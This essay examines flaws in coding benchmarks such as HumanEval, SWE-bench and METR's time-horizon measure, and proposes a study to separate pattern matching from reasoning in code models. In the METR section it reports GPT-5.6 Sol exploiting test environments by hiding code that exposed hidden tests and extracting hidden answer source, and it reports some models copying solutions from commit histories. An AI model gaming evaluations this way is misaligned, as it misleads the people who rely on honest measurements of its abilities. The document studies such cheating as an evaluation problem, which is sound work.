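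Test writers usually choose inputs deliberately, and one well-chosen test can be as effective as hundreds of random ones. The February program that ignores the exception for years like 1900 is wrong in three years out of every 400, so testing ten random years would miss the mistake about 93% of the time. Someone who knows the calendar would test 1900 and catch it.

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) measured how much limited testing had affected early scores on HumanEval. They counted an average of 9.6 tests per problem. Their tool, EvalPlus, had ChatGPT read each reference solution and suggest about 30 inputs. It then made many more by changing these slightly, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, and ran the reference solution to get the expected outputs. This raised the average to 764.1 tests per problem,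 and GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%.

One of the programs they caught was supposed to return the elements that two lists have in common, in order and without duplicates. ChatGPT's version ended roughly like this:

```
common.sort()
return list(set(common))
```

Converting the sorted list to a set can lose the order. HumanEval's tests included answers such as `[2, 3, 4]`, which Python happens to return from a set in order, so the program passed. Given two copies of `[6, 8, 1]`, it returns `[8, 1, 6]`.

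The choice of tests mattered more than the number. When Liu and colleagues cut the tests to an average of 16.1 per problem, GPT-4 scored 78.0%, nearly as low as with all 764. Tests added only to make every branch of the reference solution run barely lowered GPT-4's score, to 86.0%, while tests that had caught other models' wrong programs lowered it to 78.7%. Models evidently make many of the same mistakes, so a tester who knows those mistakes can find them with few tests.

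The extra tests also changed the ranking of models. ChatGPT had scored 73.2% on the original tests, slightly ahead of the open model Phind-CodeLlama with 71.3%. On the extended tests, Phind-CodeLlama led 67.1% to 63.4%. These models are long out of date, but later benchmarks also have problems with their tests.

### False passes and false failures

HumanEval could produce both false passes, where a wrong program passes, and false failures, where a correct program fails. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of its 164 reference solutions, including a date checker that rejected 31 December. Tests generated from that solution would have failed programs that handled the date correctly.

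If c is the share of a model's programs that are correct, a the share of correct programs that fail and b the share of wrong programs that pass, then

score = c(1 − a) + (1 − c)b

Suppose a model scores 60%. If the tests reject 10% of correct programs and accept 20% of incorrect ones, about 57% of the model's programs are correct. If the tests reject 30% of correct programs and accept 5% of incorrect ones, about 85% are correct. The same score can therefore overstate or greatly understate how often the model is right, and only an audit of the tests can show which.

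OpenAI carried out such an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source projects, each with hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the problems.

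The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the problems, was a test that required a particular implementation. One task was to make the tool pyreverse read Python's type hints. The hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct fix with a differently named function failed before the tests could run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that nobody had requested. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

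OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But it still means that about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed, even if all the others are sound. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, and the best score when OpenAI published its audit was 80.9%. The remaining failures were therefore poor evidence of what models couldn't do.

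Contamination also matters more when tests are flawed, because a model that remembers the official fix can supply details missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter called `edit_only` from a later version of the Django web framework. The hidden tests required this parameter, but the task description did not explicitly specify it.

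OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the full set), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The true share would be higher if the filter missed any broken tasks.

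Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best model had passed 80.3% of the benchmark, or about 587 tasks, but the engineers considered only 482 tasks sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Tests that check too little could explain some of these passes, but the engineers gave that as the main flaw in only 9.4% of the set, about 69 tasks. On the rest, the model may have guessed the missing requirement, remembered it, or copied the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes.

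### What maintainers would accept

Real projects also require things that tests don't measure, such as readable code. In a study published in March, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI contributions as if deciding whether to merge them. The contributions came from five models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and all but 31 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

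They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR used this figure as a baseline, so a model gets an adjusted score of 50% if the reviewers would merge its contributions for 34% of the issues. On average, the models' automated scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

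The baseline is uncertain because, with 47 solutions, the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. By a rough calculation from METR's averages, the gap would be about 16 points at the low end of that range and 30 at the high end, so uncertainty in the baseline is unlikely to explain it. METR also found that acceptance improved more slowly than automated scores, but that result largely disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

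The reasons for rejection matter more to the dispute than the size of the gap. If a maintainer rejects a contribution for ignoring the project's style, that is no sign that the model misunderstood the program. A contribution that fails to fix the fault, or breaks something else, is much better evidence of a misunderstanding. The maintainers gave all of these reasons, and the mix varied by model. For example, Claude 4 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar acceptance rates, but more of Claude 4 Opus's rejected contributions had only stylistic problems.

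METR does not claim to have found a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the style problems.

The maintainers also reviewed the 31 contributions, covering 27 issues, that had failed the automated tests. They found a valid solution for only one of those issues. OpenAI's audit examined the problems that were hardest for o3, across a wider range of projects, which may explain why its findings seem to conflict with this result. A flawed test also doesn't change the outcome if the contribution is wrong anyway.

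### One model, 11 hours or 270

METR also measures a model's ability as a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended mostly on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating (METR, 2026).

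| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

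The estimates differ so much partly because there are few long tasks. The suite in METR (2026) has 228 tasks, and 31 of them take people eight hours or longer. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. Suppose a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. A standard curve through those points, in which the log odds of success fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles, crosses 50% at eight hours. If the researchers reclassify some failures as successes so that the model completes 60% of the 32-hour tasks, the curve crosses 50% at about 100 hours, far longer than any task in the example.

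Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do the task honestly, when the model may not have tried. Counting it as success measures how well the model gets a passing result by any means. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting numbers a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Rerunning the tasks in an environment without the leaks would be more informative than further analysis of the old runs.

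A time horizon also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. OpenAI made these estimates itself and may have used different models from METR, but they suggest that an hour of work on METR's tasks is easier than an hour of work in a research group.

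*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR has since added harder kinds of task to its evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account by MIT Technology Review, describes one task in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. No unit test can score a task like this, so a high score on coding problems is little evidence of how well a model would do on it.

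### Tables that answer every question

Even perfect tests would not show how a model reached its answers. The philosopher Ned Block gave a general argument for this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation of limited length, say an hour. Its designers have already listed every sensible conversation of that length, a huge but finite number. After each remark, the machine looks up a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line from it.

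Block argued that a machine that took its replies from a prewritten list could converse as well as a person but would have the intelligence of a toaster, because the people who wrote the list had done all the thinking. If he is right, behaviour alone can't settle whether a system is intelligent, since that depends on the process that produces the behaviour. Similarly, a table with the right output for every input would behave exactly like a program that calculates the outputs.

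An obvious reply is that no such table could exist. A function that takes a list of ten whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 10²⁰ possible inputs, so a table with one byte per answer would need 10²⁰ bytes. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 64 billion bytes, less than a billionth of that. A partial table doesn't help much, because it would need about 97% of the answers to have an even chance of passing 20 random tests.

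This does not refute Block's argument, which was about what intelligence means and needed only the conceptual possibility of such a machine. Size does matter for an actual model, which could not hold a complete table for a function like this one. But that rules out lookup only if the tester picks the inputs after the model has finished training, because a table for a fixed, public benchmark can be tiny. The solutions to all 164 HumanEval problems would fit in less than 100 kilobytes.

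The reply also rules out only stored answers. A compact set of rules of thumb, like the ones Nikankin and colleagues found for subtraction in Llama 3, can pass many random tests and still fail on cases where its rules disagree, so size can't tell us which of the three accounts is right.

### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

Failures are also hard to interpret, because a model may lack an ability or the test may not have brought it out. If a model fails 300 independent attempts at a problem, we can be about 95% confident that its success rate is below 1%, but only for the prompt, tools and settings used in those attempts. For example, GPT-5.4 wrote no working Whitespace programs when it was allowed one answer per problem, but it solved all of the same problems when it could run its code.

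The wording of the prompt can also affect scores. GPT-5.2 lost 23 points on output prediction after researchers changed only the instructions. A wrong answer may show only that the model misunderstood what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

The amount of reasoning a model does before it answers can also affect its score. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning and puts its 50% time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the tasks. The older GPT-5.6 Sol reached 11.3 hours by METR's standard method, when it could reason and use tools. The two evaluations used different tasks, so the difference doesn't measure how much written reasoning adds, but a score without reasoning clearly can't be used in place of a score with it.

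A prompt can also give away part of the solution. The functions for building Brainfuck code that Sharma and colleagues gave to weaker agents did this. An instruction to write out each step, however, adds no information about the problem, so any improvement must come from abilities the model already had.

Before arguing that a model lacks an ability, researchers should try several prompts and the highest reasoning setting, and check that the model understands what they are asking. If it still fails, they can test it on simpler versions of the same task. A model that reliably tracks three variables but loses track of thirty has a limit worth reporting. If a model also fails with three, the researchers may have set up the test badly.

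### What each kind of evidence can separate

High scores on public tests fit all three accounts, so they aren't evidence for one over the others. The table gives each account's prediction for six kinds of evidence. Training controls are comparison runs with meaningless or shuffled rewards.

| Evidence | Regularity account | Meaning account | Mixture account | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
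| Public test score | High on code like the training data | High | High on common tasks | Whether the model remembered answers, and whether the tests were sound |
| Problems written after the training cutoff | High if they combine familiar techniques | High even if they need a new technique | High where the techniques are well practised | Whether a problem was new in any way except its date |
| Altered inputs, names or operators | Wrong answers that fit the familiar program | Answers that follow the altered program | Different results for different operations | Whether the change made the program harder |
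| Changed language rules | The old rules keep showing through | Answers that follow the new rules | Success where the new rules resemble known procedures | Whether a model that fails can't follow rules or can't suppress a habit |
| Altering values inside the network | Little effect on the answer | The answer changes as the program requires | An effect for some operations only | Whether larger models work in the same way |
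| Training controls | Much of the gain survives a meaningless reward | Correct rewards improve results on altered programs too | Gains stay close to the skills practised | What the model could already do with better prompting |

The evidence in the first two rows is the easiest to collect but the least useful for distinguishing pattern matching from reasoning. Tests with altered programs or changed rules distinguish them better, because a model that relies on familiar patterns then gives a specific wrong answer, like the reversions that Yang and colleagues counted.

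Altering values inside the network comes closest to answering Block, because it tests the process directly. It can also be used in the fewest cases, since researchers need access to the weights and have to know which part of the network to alter. If they alter the wrong part and nothing happens, they learn very little.

### A study that would separate the accounts

One study could combine several of these methods if it applied them to a single model whose weights and training data are both public, such as OLMo. The researchers could count how many training documents demonstrate each procedure, such as reversing a list or keeping a running total, and choose some procedures that are common in the data and some that are rare.

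For each procedure, the researchers would write new programs of different lengths and make matched versions with new names, a changed operator or a changed rule. They would keep all the programs private until the study was over. The model would predict the outputs without running any code, both with and without written reasoning. To reliably detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, the study would need about 290 programs in each condition, or fewer if the researchers compared matched pairs.

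They would then alter the values inside the network while it worked. Take this program and a version with both minus signs changed to plus:

```
total = 10
total = total - 2
total = total - 5
print(total)
```

The first version holds 8 after its second line and prints 3, while the other holds 12 and prints 17. The researchers could run the model on both and copy the hidden state representing 12 into its run on the first program, in place of the 8. If the network uses that value, it should subtract 5 and answer 7. Neither program prints 7, so recognising one of them would not produce that answer. The researchers could make the same change in the model's written steps.

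The regularity account predicts that the model will often give the familiar program's answer after a change, and that copying the 12 will rarely lead to a 7. The meaning account predicts few such mistakes and frequent 7s, even for rare procedures. The mixture account predicts that both results will depend on how many demonstrations of the procedure the training data contain. Before seeing the results, the researchers would have to write down how strong they expect that relationship to be.

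In the last stage, the researchers would train three copies of the model with reinforcement learning, one on correct test results, one on random rewards and one on test results shuffled between programs, and repeat the earlier experiments on all three. If training on correct results made the model better at tracking program state, that model should give the familiar program's answer less often than the other two, and the copied 12 should lead to a 7 more often. If the training only made the model write good programs more often, its coding score could rise without either measure changing.

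Such a study might not apply to the best commercial models, which tend to be larger than open models with published training data and may work differently. Tracked values are also easiest to look for in short programs with a few variables, and finding them there wouldn't show that the same model tracks what happens across a project with half a million lines. The researchers could at least lengthen the programs until copying a value no longer changes the answer, to find out where the effect fades.
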